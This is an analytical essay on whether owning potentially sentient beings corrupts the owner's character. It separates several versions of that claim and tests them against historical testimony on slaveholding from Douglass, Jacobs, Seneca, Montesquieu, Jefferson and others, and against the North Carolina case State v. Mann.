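# How treating potentially sentient beings as property shapes the moral character of their owners

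## What the claim says, and four versions of it

Many moral writers have claimed that owning a being that can feel makes the owner a worse person. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, described how his mistress Sophia Auld hardened once she had a slave to command. Immanuel Kant objected to cruelty towards animals because he thought it weakened people's sympathy for one another. Some writers add that owners gradually lose the ability to recognize that other beings have feelings.

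If the claim is true, it gives a reason against owning potentially sentient beings that does not rest only on harm to them. Arguments from harm are weakest when the owner feeds and houses the being well and never strikes it, and they are inconclusive when people cannot agree that the being suffers. An argument about the owner's character might still apply in both cases.

Plato and Aristotle disagreed about what owning does to people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004). Plato wanted collective ownership so that citizens would pursue a common interest. Aristotle answered that private ownership promotes prudence and responsibility, because people look after what is theirs. If he is right, the claim has to be that owning something with feelings harms the owner's character in a particular way, not that ownership in general does. Aristotle's point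 is a difficulty even for this narrower claim, since a farmer may well take better care of his own herd than a hired hand would.

### The terms

Treating a being as property means holding rights, in law or in practice, to use it, exclude others from it, sell it and dispose of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual parts of ownership as a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others to use it and a power to transfer the title. A farmer has all four over his cow, since he can milk her, go to court if someone takes her, lend her to a neighbour and sell her at auction. The law can limit what owners do with their property without ending their ownership, as when it forbids them to knock down a building in a historic district or beat a dog. People can also treat a being as property without a valid title. A trafficker who locks workers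 up and sells them to another gang does so, though no court would recognize him as their owner.

Domination is the power to interfere with others at will without having to answer for it, whether or not one uses that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives a standard example, the "benevolent" or lazy slaver, who does not interfere with the people he holds but still dominates them because he could start at any time. Domination can also exist without ownership. On this definition, a mob boss who extorts money from a shopkeeper dominates him without owning him. Some theorists disagree because they count power as domination only if a society treats it as legitimate.

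Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a dog's pain when it has a thorn in its paw. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) defines it similarly, as a capacity for positive and negative experiences. A potentially sentient being is one that may well be sentient, though this is not established or agreed, and a crab is a fair example.

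Moral character means a person's lasting dispositions to notice, feel, judge and act well or badly towards others. One outburst of temper is weak evidence of a person's character. A foreman who for years fails to notice that one of his workers is limping has a flaw of character, even if he never raises his voice.

### Two ways of seeing less in someone

Dehumanisation means regarding or treating people as less than human, by likening them to animals or objects. Propagandists do this openly when they call a minority vermin. The psychologist Haslam argued in *Dehumanization* (2006) that the word covers two processes, because people have two ideas of what it is to be human.

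One idea of humanness covers the traits that separate humans from other animals: refinement, civility, moral sensibility, self-control and higher thought. Someone who denies these traits to others sees them as animals, coarse, childlike and driven by appetite, and typically feels disgust and contempt. The other idea covers traits that are central to human nature whether or not animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity, individual will and depth. Someone who denies these traits to others sees them as cold, passive and interchangeable, like objects or machines, and typically feels indifference. Racist comparisons of Africans with apes are an example of the animal form. Critics of modern medicine describe the machine form when they complain of doctors who treat a patient as a defective mechanism.

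Both forms can occur without hatred or war. In a test of automatic associations, Haslam and a colleague found that people linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Haslam also reports the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of seven components of objectification, which separates "ownership" from "denial of subjectivity" (believing that someone's feelings can be neglected). This allows for an owner who trades in people and knows quite well what they feel.

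Dehumanisation doesn't apply to animals, so the useful notion for them is mind attribution, the degree to which someone credits another being with thoughts and feelings. The standard starting point is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which used 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, the respondent compared thirteen characters in pairs, among them an infant, a grown man, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman and God, either on one mental capacity (which of these two is more able to feel pain?) or on one personal judgement. A factor analysis, which identifies capacities that rise and fall together across the characters, produced two dimensions. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and six other capacities, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others, and accounted for 8%.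 Respondents credited God with much Agency but little Experience.

Experience and Agency correlated with different moral judgements. How painful respondents would find it to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its Experience and 0.26 with its Agency. How much punishment a character would deserve for causing a death correlated at 0.22 with its Experience and 0.82 with its Agency. These correlations are across thirteen characters rated by visitors to a website, and psychologists still argue over whether two dimensions are enough. The correlations indicate that Experience is the relevant dimension here, since it includes sentience, but they do not show that a person who comes to credit a being with less Experience will then hurt it more readily.

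Haslam's two forms only partly match these dimensions. Likening people to animals mostly denies them Agency but still grants them hunger, fear and rage, so an owner who thinks this way can have no doubt that a whip hurts. Likening them to machines denies them emotion, which is part of Experience, but also will, which is part of Agency. The historical racist portraits that Haslam surveys match even less well, because they combine bestial appetites with an unusual tolerance of pain.

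### Four claims

"Owning makes the owner worse" leaves open towards whom the owner becomes worse, and in what respect. It can mean four different things, which an invented example helps to separate. At thirty, Ruth Calder inherits a farm in a slave society and the twelve people enslaved there, and she decides to keep them enslaved.

The local claim is that owning makes the owner worse towards the beings owned. Suppose Calder once stopped an overseer from whipping someone, and ten years later she orders whippings herself. That would support the claim, and the support would be stronger if a similar cousin, who inherited only land, grew no harsher towards his hired hands. The claim would lose support if owners in general did not harden over the years, or if attachment made them gentler. Another test is to compare owners with managers and guardians who have as much power but do not own the beings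 in their charge. If the managers and guardians harden just as fast, the power explains the change and ownership adds nothing.

The carry-over claim is that owning makes the owner worse towards others who are not owned. If Calder has hardened towards the people she owns but is as patient with her children and as fair with her neighbours as before, the local claim is true of her and the carry-over claim is false. She might instead treat the people she owns with care, because they cost money, but lose her temper with her husband because she has grown used to being obeyed. Evidence for carry-over would be a larger rise in callousness or violence towards family, employees or strangers among people who become owners than among similar people who do not. Owners whose cruelty was reliably confined to those they owned would be evidence against it.

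The perception claim, that owning makes the owner less able to recognise sentience, has a narrow form about the beings owned and a wide form about anyone's feelings. Calder wants extra work from one of the women she owns, so she threatens to sell the woman's son. The threat works because Calder understands what the loss would mean, so she treats the woman abominably with nothing wrong with her perception. The reverse case is harder to construct because character, as defined above, includes noticing. An owner who stops noticing the feelings of those she owns is to that extent already worse towards them. The narrow perception claim therefore implies part of the local claim, but the local claim can be true by itself.

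A good test of the perception claim would show owners and comparable non-owners the same signs of pain, such as a facial expression or a gait, and count who misses more. Low ratings of a being's capacity to suffer would not be enough, because owners have a motive to give them. In motivated denial of mind, a person credits a being with less mind because doing so excuses how they treat it, though they may still be able to recognise its pain. To check for this, an experimenter could pay for accuracy. If the owners' estimates then rose to match everyone else's, their ability was intact. Haslam cites an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues in which participants were especially harsh to people stripped of human qualities. That result shows how dehumanising people affects conduct towards them, not whether owning a being makes someone perceive less of its pain.

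The philosopher Tanesini, in *Intellectual Vices in Conditions of Oppression*, suggests one way this might happen. She argues that oppression helps to create and maintain vices of superiority, such as arrogance and narcissism. An arrogant owner who dismisses what enslaved people tell him about their own pain ignores the best evidence of it. But she writes about oppression in general, so we would still need a reason to single out ownership.

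If Calder is kind, punishes nobody, sells nobody, notices grief when it is there and behaves well to everyone outside the farm, none of the claims so far applies to her. According to the constitutive claim, she still has a vice, because being a willing owner of a sentient being is itself a vice. No survey could settle this, so the evidence has to be argument and judgement about cases. In the claim's favour, most people would think less of the kind Calder if they learned that she could free all twelve without loss to anyone and preferred not to. A natural explanation is that she has a lasting disposition to regard other people's lives as hers to do with as she likes. A willing owner with every other virtue and no such disposition would be a counterexample.

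The constitutive claim depends on the word "willing", because some people own others unwillingly. A man who buys his own wife because the law forbids freeing her is her legal owner, but he would free her if he could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about men under patriarchy: a man may reject the system, try to undermine it and still have unjust power over women. Domination is a fact about someone's position, so a critic can grant that Calder dominates twelve people unjustly while denying that the injustice is a flaw in her character. Her willingness has to be what makes it one. That seems right for an owner who has heard the case against slavery and shrugs, but less clearly so for one who has never heard anybody question it. The constitutive claim is harder to accept for animals, since it implies that nearly everyone who happily owns a dog has a vice. Its defenders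 must either accept that or define the vice more narrowly than willing ownership, perhaps as a readiness to sell and discard the animal.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

For *Animal Images Database* (2019), Possidónio, Graça and colleagues had 509 Portuguese adults each rate twelve animals, drawn at random from a set of 120 that ranged from gorillas to clams. The 72% who currently had a pet rated the animals' capacity to feel 0.27 standard deviations higher than the other participants did, and their capacity to think 0.33 standard deviations higher. These gaps are modest, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if owning an animal generally dulled people's perception of animals' minds.

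But the survey measured people only once, so the difference between owners and others may have existed before ownership. This would be a selection effect, in which people who already attribute more mental life to animals are more likely to get a dog. Participants who had kept an animal in childhood also gave higher ratings for thinking, by 0.30. Children have less say in whether to get a pet, but selection could still explain this result, because their parents chose and parents also pass on their attitudes.

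Selection can just as easily make owning seem to corrupt people when it does not. If callous people are more willing to buy slaves, slaveholders will look callous even if owning changes nobody. If kinder owners free or sell their slaves, the remaining owners will look worse over time even if none of them changes. The best remedy is to follow the same people from before they become owners. Studying heirs helps somewhat because they do not choose to become owners the way buyers do, but they grew up in owners' households and can refuse to keep what they inherit.

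A society's rules can also shape the character of people who own nobody, which makes the effect of ownership harder to isolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that white southerners kept Jim Crow going largely through their ordinary lives as parents, teachers and salesmen. In a slave society, the planter's neighbour who owns nobody has learned much the same contempt, has perhaps ridden on the same patrols, and hopes to buy someone when he can afford it. A comparison of the two could find no difference in character even though slavery had damaged both. Comparing whole societies avoids this problem, but slave and free societies also differ in wealth, religion, law and much else.

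An owner can also behave worse without having become a worse person. Some theorists treat impunity as central to domination, meaning that the powerful person can wrong the other and expect no consequences. A man given impunity may simply do what he was always inclined to do. Conduct can also improve without any change in character. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical society whose law lets the powerful put a person in the stocks but no longer lets them whip him. Whippings would stop even if nobody had become kinder. A better sign of changed character is conduct that persists once the power has gone, as when a former owner who was not brutal before he became an owner is still brutal years after emancipation, towards people he has no hold over. Such evidence is rare, and most testimony about owners describes what they did while they could do as they liked.

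### The owner's soul and the victim's suffering

There is something unpleasant about focusing on how ownership affects the owner's character. If a woman is sold away from her children, a moralist who starts talking about how the sale coarsens the seller has his priorities wrong. One worry is that this gives more attention to the powerful, who already get plenty. Another is that if the objection to slavery were the damage it does to owners, then slavery that didn't damage them would be acceptable, and a reformer could meet the objection by teaching masters better manners or having hired men do the whipping.

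The usual reply is that the two complaints are compatible. One practice can injure the person who suffers it and corrupt the person who profits from it, and a writer who points out the corruption has not withdrawn the charge of injury. The reply can go further. Indifference to someone's pain is a vice because the pain matters, so in most versions the complaint about the owner presupposes the complaint of the owned. (Kant's argument about animals is the awkward exception, since he thought that people owe animals nothing directly.)

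Victims can suffer damage to their character too. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Lisa Tessman argues in *Burdened Virtues* that oppression can prevent the oppressed from developing or exercising virtues, and that the traits they need to resist it may harm them morally. Damage to character can therefore be part of the victim's complaint as well as part of the case against the owner.

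The reply answers the logical part of the worry, provided nobody treats an owner's good character as a justification for ownership. Even if Calder were still kind after forty years of owning twelve people, Calder would owe them their freedom.

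## What witnesses said slaveholding did to slaveholders

Some of the harshest testimony about slaveholders comes from slaveholders themselves. Seneca and Plutarch owned slaves under the Roman Empire, and Thomas Jefferson owned about six hundred people in Virginia over his lifetime. Frederick Douglass and Harriet Jacobs wrote about the families that had enslaved them. The French philosopher Montesquieu and the Boston minister William Ellery Channing were outsiders who argued mainly from their views of human nature. All of them thought slaveholding was dangerous to the slaveholder, but they gave different reasons, which support different versions of that claim.

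### Anger that nobody can answer

The physician Galen collected stories of masters who struck their slaves in a rage. In *On the Passions and Errors of the Soul*, he tells how the emperor Hadrian lost his temper and blinded a slave in one eye with a stylus. Hadrian was ashamed and offered the man any gift he liked, but the man wanted only his eye. Robertson (2021), in *How Stoicism Cures Anger*, calls this Galen's most striking case of anger. Galen also describes a friend from Crete, generous and good company, who beat his servants with whatever was to hand. On the road to Athens, the friend gashed two slaves' heads with a sheathed blade because they could not find some baggage. Later he handed Galen a strap and begged to be flogged.

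Both masters could see that they had hurt someone, and the Cretan was pleasant to people he did not own. The stories therefore fit the local claim better than the others, but Galen does not say that owning slaves gave either man his temper. The Hadrian story is hearsay, since Hadrian died when Galen was a boy. Galen also had reasons to choose vivid cases. The Cambridge chapter *Affections and Errors of the Soul* describes his book as popular moral advice in which he takes care to present himself as an authority.

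Plutarch came closer to an explanation in his dialogue on controlling anger (available in English on Perseus). A man named Fundanus says that masters slip into rage with slaves because nobody is there to oppose or prevent them, and he compares absolute power to slippery ground. His wife and friends made things worse by telling him he was too soft. He eventually decided he would rather let his slaves get worse through leniency than warp himself by punishing them in anger. On this account, even a man no angrier than his neighbours will behave worse at home, because he lacks the restraints he faces elsewhere. That affects his character only if each outburst makes him more prone to the next.

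Seneca, in *On Master and Slave*, thought that owning slaves changed masters. He describes dinners at which slaves stood hungry all night and were beaten for a cough or a sneeze. Rich Romans lived in such luxury, he says, that anything that didn't suit their whims enraged them. They took on "the temper of kings", who are safe from injury but look for offences as a reason to hurt people. Masters excused their cruelty by repeating that a man has as many enemies as he has slaves. Seneca answered that the slaves were not enemies when their masters acquired them, and that cruelty made them so.

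But luxury explains most of this, and a millionaire with forty hired footmen might be affected the same way. Seneca believed that earlier Romans had talked with their slaves at dinner and treated them as members of the household. *The Perversion of Nature in the Slavery of Seneca's 47th Letter* contrasts this friendly slavery with the fearful, hostile kind he saw in the city in his own day. Seneca advised his friend Lucilius to go on being a kindly master, but did not suggest that he free any of his slaves.

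Montesquieu attributed the damage to the power itself. In Book XV of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he wrote that a master with unlimited authority "insensibly accustoms himself to the want of all moral virtues" and becomes fierce, hasty, severe, lustful and cruel. If the change is too gradual for the master to notice, as "insensibly" implies, his assurance that he has not changed is weak evidence.

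Taken literally, the sentence is too strong, since a single honest slaveholder would refute it. Later in the book, Montesquieu himself says that the early Romans lived, worked and ate with their slaves and treated them justly, and that they turned cruel only once slaves had become instruments of luxury and pride. He could answer that custom restrained the early masters, so their authority was never unlimited in practice. In that case, ownership corrupts to the extent that it brings unchecked power. Neither he nor Seneca supports his praise of the early masters with testimony from their slaves.

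### Children, pride and sex

In Query XVIII of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Jefferson worried about slaveholders' children. He described how a child watches a parent rage at a slave, copies the expression and tries it out on smaller slaves. Jefferson thought only a "prodigy" could keep his manners and morals intact after years of this daily exercise in tyranny. He added that a parent ought to control himself when his child is in the room, but that most did not.

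If Jefferson was right, much of the damage came before ownership. A planter's sons grew up practicing tyranny over enslaved people, whether or not they later inherited any. Comparing the sons who became owners with those who did not would therefore miss much of the harm.

Children can also treat a parent as a warning. *Don't Blame Mother*, on the website Explore Galen, quotes Galen's description of his mother, who sometimes bit her maidservants and constantly screamed at his father. He says that he compared his parents and decided to follow his father. But he had a calmer parent at home to copy, and we have only his word for how well he did it. It is also unclear whether his mother developed her temper by abusing her maids and then turned it on her husband, or was simply bad-tempered with everyone.

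Channing, in *Slavery* (1835), argued that slavery also corrupted how slaveholders treated their equals. He thought the habit of absolute command strengthened a passion for power, which made a man quick to resent slights, anxious about his reputation and ready to take revenge even when the law forbade it. His other main topic was sex. Masters had power over women who could not refuse them, young men grew up with this temptation, and the resulting infidelity damaged the masters' marriages. Some masters had children by the women they owned and left those children in slavery, and Channing feared that a few sold them.

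Channing also argued that a master who sees slaves in a degraded state every day may treat them in an inhuman way that "he never dreams to be cruel". He concluded that a slaveholder's clear conscience did not prove that he treated his slaves humanely.

Channing also considered an awkward comparison with parents, whose almost absolute power over infants does not usually make them cruel. He answered that love protects the child, though not always, whereas a slaveholder profits from the slave and belongs to a society that despises the slave's race. That seems right, but it means that power alone does not reliably corrupt people. It also leaves open how much owning a being harms an owner who is fond of it.

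Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, saw from inside a slaveholder's house what Channing was describing. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), she tells how a doctor, whom she calls Flint, began to press her for sex when she was fifteen. His wife knew and took out her jealousy on Jacobs. Mrs. Flint could sit in an easy chair and watch a whipping until the blood ran, and she would spit in the cooking pots so that the cook and her children could not eat what was left. Jacobs thought slavery made white fathers cruel and sensual and their sons violent, and that it contaminated the daughters, who overheard their parents' quarrels and learned the cause. She said humane slaveholders existed but were few.

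Jacobs's first mistress was kind to her. She taught Jacobs to read and spell, and treated her so well that Jacobs's family expected her mistress's will to free her. Instead, the will left her to a five-year-old niece. The mistress had also taught Jacobs to love her neighbour as herself, and Jacobs supposed that she had not counted a slave as a neighbour. The mistress was not cruel, and there is no sign that she had hardened over the years. But she could have freed a child she was fond of and gave her away as a present, which is close to what is wrong with a willing owner under the constitutive claim.

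### Sophia Auld

Most of this testimony describes people who had been masters for years, but in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, An American Slave* (1845), Douglass describes someone becoming one.

Douglass was about eight when he went to live in Baltimore with Hugh and Sophia Auld. Sophia had worked as a weaver before she married and had never had a slave under her control. Douglass had learned to cringe in front of white women, but this seemed to disturb her, and she did not think it impudent of him to look her in the face. She soon began to teach him the alphabet, and then how to spell words of three or four letters.

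When Hugh Auld discovered that his wife, Sophia, was teaching the young Frederick Douglass to read, he forbade it. He told her that teaching a slave to read was unlawful and unsafe, and that it would make the boy discontented, unmanageable and worthless to his master.

Sophia stopped teaching Douglass, which he called the first step in her decline. She then went further than her husband had asked. Nothing made her angrier than seeing Douglass with a newspaper, and she would rush at him and snatch it away. If he stayed alone in a room for long, she suspected him of having a book and made him account for himself. He remembered that she had once fed the hungry and wept for anyone in trouble. He thought slavery had stripped her of these qualities, and he blamed "the fatal poison of irresponsible power" for the change.

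About ten years after he first met the Aulds, Douglass was living with them again and working in a Baltimore shipyard. White workers there beat him, and he came home with his face covered in blood and one eye swollen shut. Whatever slaveholding had done to Sophia, she could still recognise his pain and be moved by it. She wept, washed his face, bound up his head and put a piece of fresh beef over the eye.

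This is good evidence for the local claim, as far as one case can be. A selection effect is an unlikely explanation, because she did not go looking for a slave and was unusually kind to the one she was sent. But she may have been obeying her husband and protecting the household's interests, since he had just told her how a slave's mistress ought to behave and what would happen if she did not. Her zeal went well beyond obedience, which counts against this explanation, though frightened people can be zealous too. She may also have changed because Douglass was growing from a child into a young man who wanted to leave.

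Douglass's account gives less support to the claim that slaveholding changed how owners treated other people. He says that Sophia Auld lost her tenderness towards people in general, but he gives far less detail about this than about her anger at seeing him with a newspaper.

Sophia Auld never legally owned Frederick Douglass. He belonged to Aaron Anthony and later to Thomas Auld, her husband's brother. She could command and punish him but could not sell him, so we cannot tell from her story whether owning someone changes a person more than holding that kind of power does.

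### The defence of mastery

Defenders of slavery replied that owning slaves improved the owner's character. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, argued in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that people naturally care for what belongs to them. He said a man loves even a useless dog because it is his, and thought the same feeling protected slaves, whereas a northern employer could dismiss a sick workman and forget him. James Henry Hammond, a former governor of South Carolina, wrote to the English abolitionist Thomas Clarkson in 1845 that slaveholders were as a rule kinder than husbands and fathers usually are. He added that a master who overworked or underfed his slaves lost his neighbours' respect. Channing reports that slaveholders also prided themselves on a lofty spirit and a sense of dignity.

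The claim that owners take care of their property is partly true. Aristotle made a similar point, and an owner does have reasons to keep a slave alive and fit for work. Channing replied that owners' financial interest did not save carthorses in the street from brutal treatment. A master can also make a slave miserable for decades without lowering the slave's price. Fitzhugh is more persuasive on affection, which some masters certainly felt, but Jacobs's first mistress was affectionate too and still bequeathed her to a niece.

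The best argument that slaveholding could teach self-command comes from Plutarch, who was not defending slavery. Plutarch's speaker Fundanus says that temper is the passion people can best learn to control by practising on servants. If so, a household of slaves could make a conscientious man calmer than he would otherwise have been. The article *Plutarch's Anger in Aullus Gellius, Noctes Atticae, 1,26* sets this teaching beside a story about Plutarch himself. He was having a slave whipped, and the man cried out that it was shameful for a philosopher who had written against anger to be so angry. Plutarch replied quietly that his face was not red and he was not shouting, but his self-command did not spare the slave, because he told the man with the whip to carry on while they discussed the matter.

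Douglass confirms part of Hammond's claim about honour. He says that few masters in Baltimore wanted a reputation for cruelty, and that every one of them wanted his neighbours to know he fed his slaves well. Most gave them enough to eat. One exception was Mrs. Hamilton, who lived across the street from the Aulds. She sat with a rawhide whip beside her and struck two young women, Henrietta and Mary, as they passed. Mary's head was covered with festering sores, and she fought the pigs for scraps. Douglass thought that city masters generally behaved better than planters because they had neighbours who owned no slaves and could hear the screams. If he is right, shame restrained them, which fits the view that unchecked power is the danger but does not show that mastery had made anyone honourable.

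Hammond's conduct is a reason to distrust his description of masters. His private papers show that he sexually exploited an enslaved woman and later her young daughter. His neighbours' opinion protected neither of them, and the law offered little help, since in State v. Mann (1829) North Carolina's highest court held that a master's power had to be absolute.

Some defenders also claimed Montesquieu for their side. The proslavery book *Liberty and Slavery* says that abolitionists seldom quote him fairly, and cites his remark that slavery is easier to reconcile with reason in hot countries, where only fear of punishment will make people work. He did write that, but a page later he wrote that perhaps no climate on earth made free labour impossible. *Montesquieu on Slavery* (2023) interprets the whole discussion as satire so subtle that both sides of the later debate could cite him. The remark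 about climate concerns whether slavery can be justified in some places, so a reader could accept it and still believe that slavery ruins the master.

### How much the witnesses knew

Jefferson is an unusual witness because he was testifying against his own class, and indirectly against his own upbringing. People tend to believe admissions of that kind, and he had the opportunity to observe what he described. But he gave up little by making the admission. Jorati (2025), in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, points out that he did not free the people on his plantation during his lifetime or use his considerable political power to press for abolition. He either counted himself among the prodigies whom slavery did not deprave or accepted that it had depraved him too. His example also shows that a man can understand the harm slaveholding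 does and still continue to hold slaves.

Channing had worked as a tutor in Richmond when he was young, but he declined to rest his case on anything he or others had seen. He said the only witness he called was the reader's own heart. Even if millions of people told him that slaves suffered little from cruelty, he would not believe them, because he knew too much about human nature. Since no testimony could change his conclusion, testimony also adds little support to it, and Channing is better read as making an argument than as a witness.

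Douglass wrote to end slavery, and when the *Narrative* appeared he was a paid lecturer for an antislavery society. In its preface, the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison notes that Douglass named places and people, so anyone could disprove the story if it were false. That is a reason to trust his account of the lessons and the newspapers, but less of a reason to trust his explanation of why Sophia Auld changed. Channing had used the phrase "irresponsible power" ten years earlier, and abolitionists already had a theory of what power did to masters. Douglass may have interpreted her change to fit it. He was also a child when she changed, and he wrote about it almost twenty years later.

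Several writers denied that slaveholders had been worse people to begin with. Channing said he judged their character by his own. Montesquieu thought almost anyone would be pleased to be master of other people's goods, honour and lives. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave in the Caribbean and bought his freedom, did not believe slave dealers were born worse than other men, and thought they might have been generous and tender-hearted in another line of work. None of the three could check how these people would have turned out in other circumstances, but Equiano had known many dealers and had more reason than most to think they were simply bad.

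The agreement among the witnesses is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read one another or the same books, and several of them were campaigning. The agreement between Jefferson and Douglass is stronger evidence, since Jefferson gained from slavery while Douglass suffered under it, and both describe masters becoming prone to rage through practice.

### Owners who gave it up

Robert Carter III, one of Virginia's great planters, had owned slaves for most of his life. In 1791, aged sixty-three, he began to free hundreds of people in stages after his religious views changed under Baptist influence. It was the largest manumission in the United States before the Civil War. His family and neighbours objected strongly. His son George tried and failed to stop the process, and went on to own slaves himself and become one of the richest men in his county.

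Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in Charleston in the house of a judge who held many slaves. As a girl, Sarah taught her maid to read at night, with the keyhole covered, because the law forbade it. The sisters moved north and became two of the country's best-known abolitionist speakers. Their brother Henry, raised in the same house, beat his slaves and had three sons with Nancy Weston, a woman he owned. He left her and the boys to one of his white sons, who later forced the boys into service.

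These cases refute the strongest form of the claim. Carter kept some moral virtue through decades of ownership, and the Grimké sisters did not grow up to copy what they had seen. But few of the witnesses claimed that much. Channing said he meant general tendencies with exceptions, and Jefferson allowed that a prodigy might keep his morals. Testing the weaker claim requires knowing how often owners turned out like Carter. Virginia had let masters free their slaves by deed since 1782, and most never did. That doesn't prove that slavery had corrupted them, because freeing people was expensive and someone who had never owned a slave might also have balked at the price.

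The two families also show how much people in the same household could differ. Jefferson's theory cannot by itself explain why Henry and Sarah Grimké diverged. Religion and temperament may have played a part, and so may sex, since Henry had authority over slaves that his sisters mostly lacked.

John Newton, who captained slave ships for about four years and later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", is better evidence for blindness. He was already a Christian when he took command, and he later said that he had no scruples about the trade's lawfulness while he was in it. More than thirty years after he left, he published an attack on the trade and argued that it hardened the men who worked in it. His eventual disgust suggests that whatever had stopped him from seeing the wrong was not permanent, but we can't tell from it whether the trade had blinded him or whether, like most Englishmen at the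 time, he had never thought to question it.

Owners like Carter who renounced slaveholding also create a selection effect, because the owners who remain look harsher on average. A clean test would require slave ownership to be assigned at random. That rarely happened, although a Georgia land lottery in 1832 came close by distributing wealth at random.

### The same argument about the enslaved

Jorati mainly discusses a companion argument, that slavery damages the minds and characters of the enslaved. Defenders of slavery claimed that it was permissible to enslave people who naturally lacked some quality, such as foresight, and that Black people naturally lacked it. Many eighteenth-century opponents disputed only the claim that this lack was natural. The Quaker John Woolman asked white readers whether they would be any less abject if they and their ancestors had spent their lives in servitude,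 uneducated and despised by everyone. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, added that Africans living in Africa were not inferior to Europeans in any way, so slavery had to explain any difference on the plantations.

The argument that slavery damaged the character of enslaved people was popular because writers who used it conceded so much to the other side, and Jorati thinks this also made it dangerous. They often accepted that enslaved people really were lazy or deceitful, which reinforced the stereotypes they were trying to explain away. Some then cited the supposed damage as a reason to delay emancipation. The Philadelphia physician Benjamin Rush said that slavery had debased people's moral faculties, and proposed that those it had made unfit for freedom should stay in slavery for the good of society. Jefferson wrote that giving liberty to people whose habits had formed in slavery was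 like abandoning children.

Jorati notes that Woolman, Equiano and Benjamin Franklin all argued that slavery also damaged enslavers. This argument carries a risk, because a master whom slavery made cruel can present himself as one of its casualties and ask for sympathy or more time. He has a much weaker case than the people he enslaves, since he profits from slavery and can give it up, as Carter did.

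Jorati also shows that apparent damage to character may have another explanation. Jefferson denied that theft by slaves showed any defect in their moral sense. He argued that because the law gave them no property, they had no reason to respect other people's. The same caution applies to masters. A planter who whips people to get the cotton picked may be no angrier or more callous than he was at twenty. He may be coldly doing what slavery rewards. If so, the local claim is true of his conduct, but it is unclear whether his character has changed.

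Some Black writers thought that much of the damage to the enslaved was deliberate in this way. Equiano accused slaveholders of believing it necessary to keep people ignorant. Absalom Jones and Richard Allen, Philadelphia clergymen who had grown up in slavery, said that enslavers did what they could to stop Black people from rising and then blamed them for not having risen. Hugh Auld's speech to his wife supports them. He was afraid that the boy would learn to read and would then be impossible to keep enslaved, and he did not claim that the boy was too stupid to learn.

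## Why legal ownership might matter more than ordinary power

Sophia Auld hardened although she never legally owned Frederick Douglass, and most of the other witnesses blamed power more than legal title. If power alone causes the harm, then what they said about masters applies equally to employers, parents and army officers, and owning a being that can feel has no special effect on the owner. A claim about ownership in particular requires a reason to think that legal ownership affects character beyond the effect of power.

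An employer can bully a clerk, but the clerk can resign or sue. A mother has almost complete control over her baby, but she loses it as the child grows up, and the state can take the child away if she abuses it. A sergeant can order a private into danger, but only under rules others wrote, and a court martial can try him for breaking them. Slaveholders rarely had to answer for what they did, could sell the people they owned, and had money invested in those people's bodies. Owners of animals can also sell them and have money invested in them, though the law usually holds owners to account for gross cruelty.

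### Answering to nobody

Montesquieu plausibly blamed unlimited authority for the harm slavery does to a master's character. People often find out that they have been unfair because somebody objects, walks out or takes them to court. A master whose slaves dare not complain gets none of this correction. He also never has to explain an order, so he can lose the habit of asking himself whether he could justify it.

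Slaveholders faced some restraint from neighbours, ministers and sometimes their own consciences, and the law could have restrained them further without abolishing slavery. In State v. Mann (1829), North Carolina's highest court had to decide whether unaccountable power was essential to slavery or only a common abuse of it.

In 1828 John Mann hired an enslaved woman, Lydia, for a year. Her owner, Elizabeth Jones, was an orphan and still a minor, so a guardian had arranged the hire. According to ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina that reprints the judgment, Lydia committed a small offence and ran when Mann began to punish her. He called to her to stop, and when she didn't, he shot and wounded her. The state prosecuted him for assault. The trial judge told the jurors that Mann had only a limited kind of property in Lydia, so they should convict him if they thought the punishment cruel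 and out of proportion to the offence, and they did.

Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction. He reasoned that a hirer and an owner both want a slave's services, so the hirer needs the same powers and counts as the owner for the time being. The question then was whether the state could prosecute an owner for beating his own slave. Ruffin said nobody had ever tried, and he took this as the best evidence of how much power the community thought a master needed.

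The lawyers had compared slaveholders with parents, tutors and the masters of apprentices, whose authority the law limits. Ruffin thought the comparison hopeless. A parent or tutor aims at the happiness of a child who will grow up free, and so relies mainly on instruction, using moderate force only to support it. A slave works all her life for somebody else's profit. Ruffin argued that nobody could persuade her that she owed this work as a duty or that it would make her happy, since even the stupidest person would know this was false. The master therefore needs obedience from someone "who has no will of his own", and Ruffin thought that only uncontrolled authority over the body could produce it. He wrote that the master's power "must be absolute, to render the submission of the slave perfect".

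Ruffin also thought that a court could not take away only part of this power, because a judge who asked which of a master's powers were right would probably end up abolishing all of them. He believed that if slaves could appeal to a court, they would provoke their masters, who would take bloody revenge in private, where nobody could punish them. He seems to have taken it for granted that masters would behave like this.

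Ruffin exaggerated when he called the power absolute. In the same judgment he made an exception for anything a statute forbade, and in 1839 he upheld the death sentence of a master who had killed an enslaved woman, a decision that slavery in North Carolina survived. ANCHOR notes that earlier courts had convicted hirers for brutal attacks on enslaved people, and that historians know of few later cases that gave a hirer an owner's full rights. They suspect Ruffin was responding to calls for tougher laws from elite slaveholders, who were frightened by the revolution in Haiti and attempted revolts in Richmond and Charleston.

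A weaker version of his argument is still convincing. Someone who wants a lifetime of unpaid work from a person who would rather leave must be able to hurt her, and she must have little hope of appeal. An employer doesn't need that power because his workers benefit from the arrangement. Owning a person differs from employing one in this way, but the argument doesn't extend to owning a pet dog.

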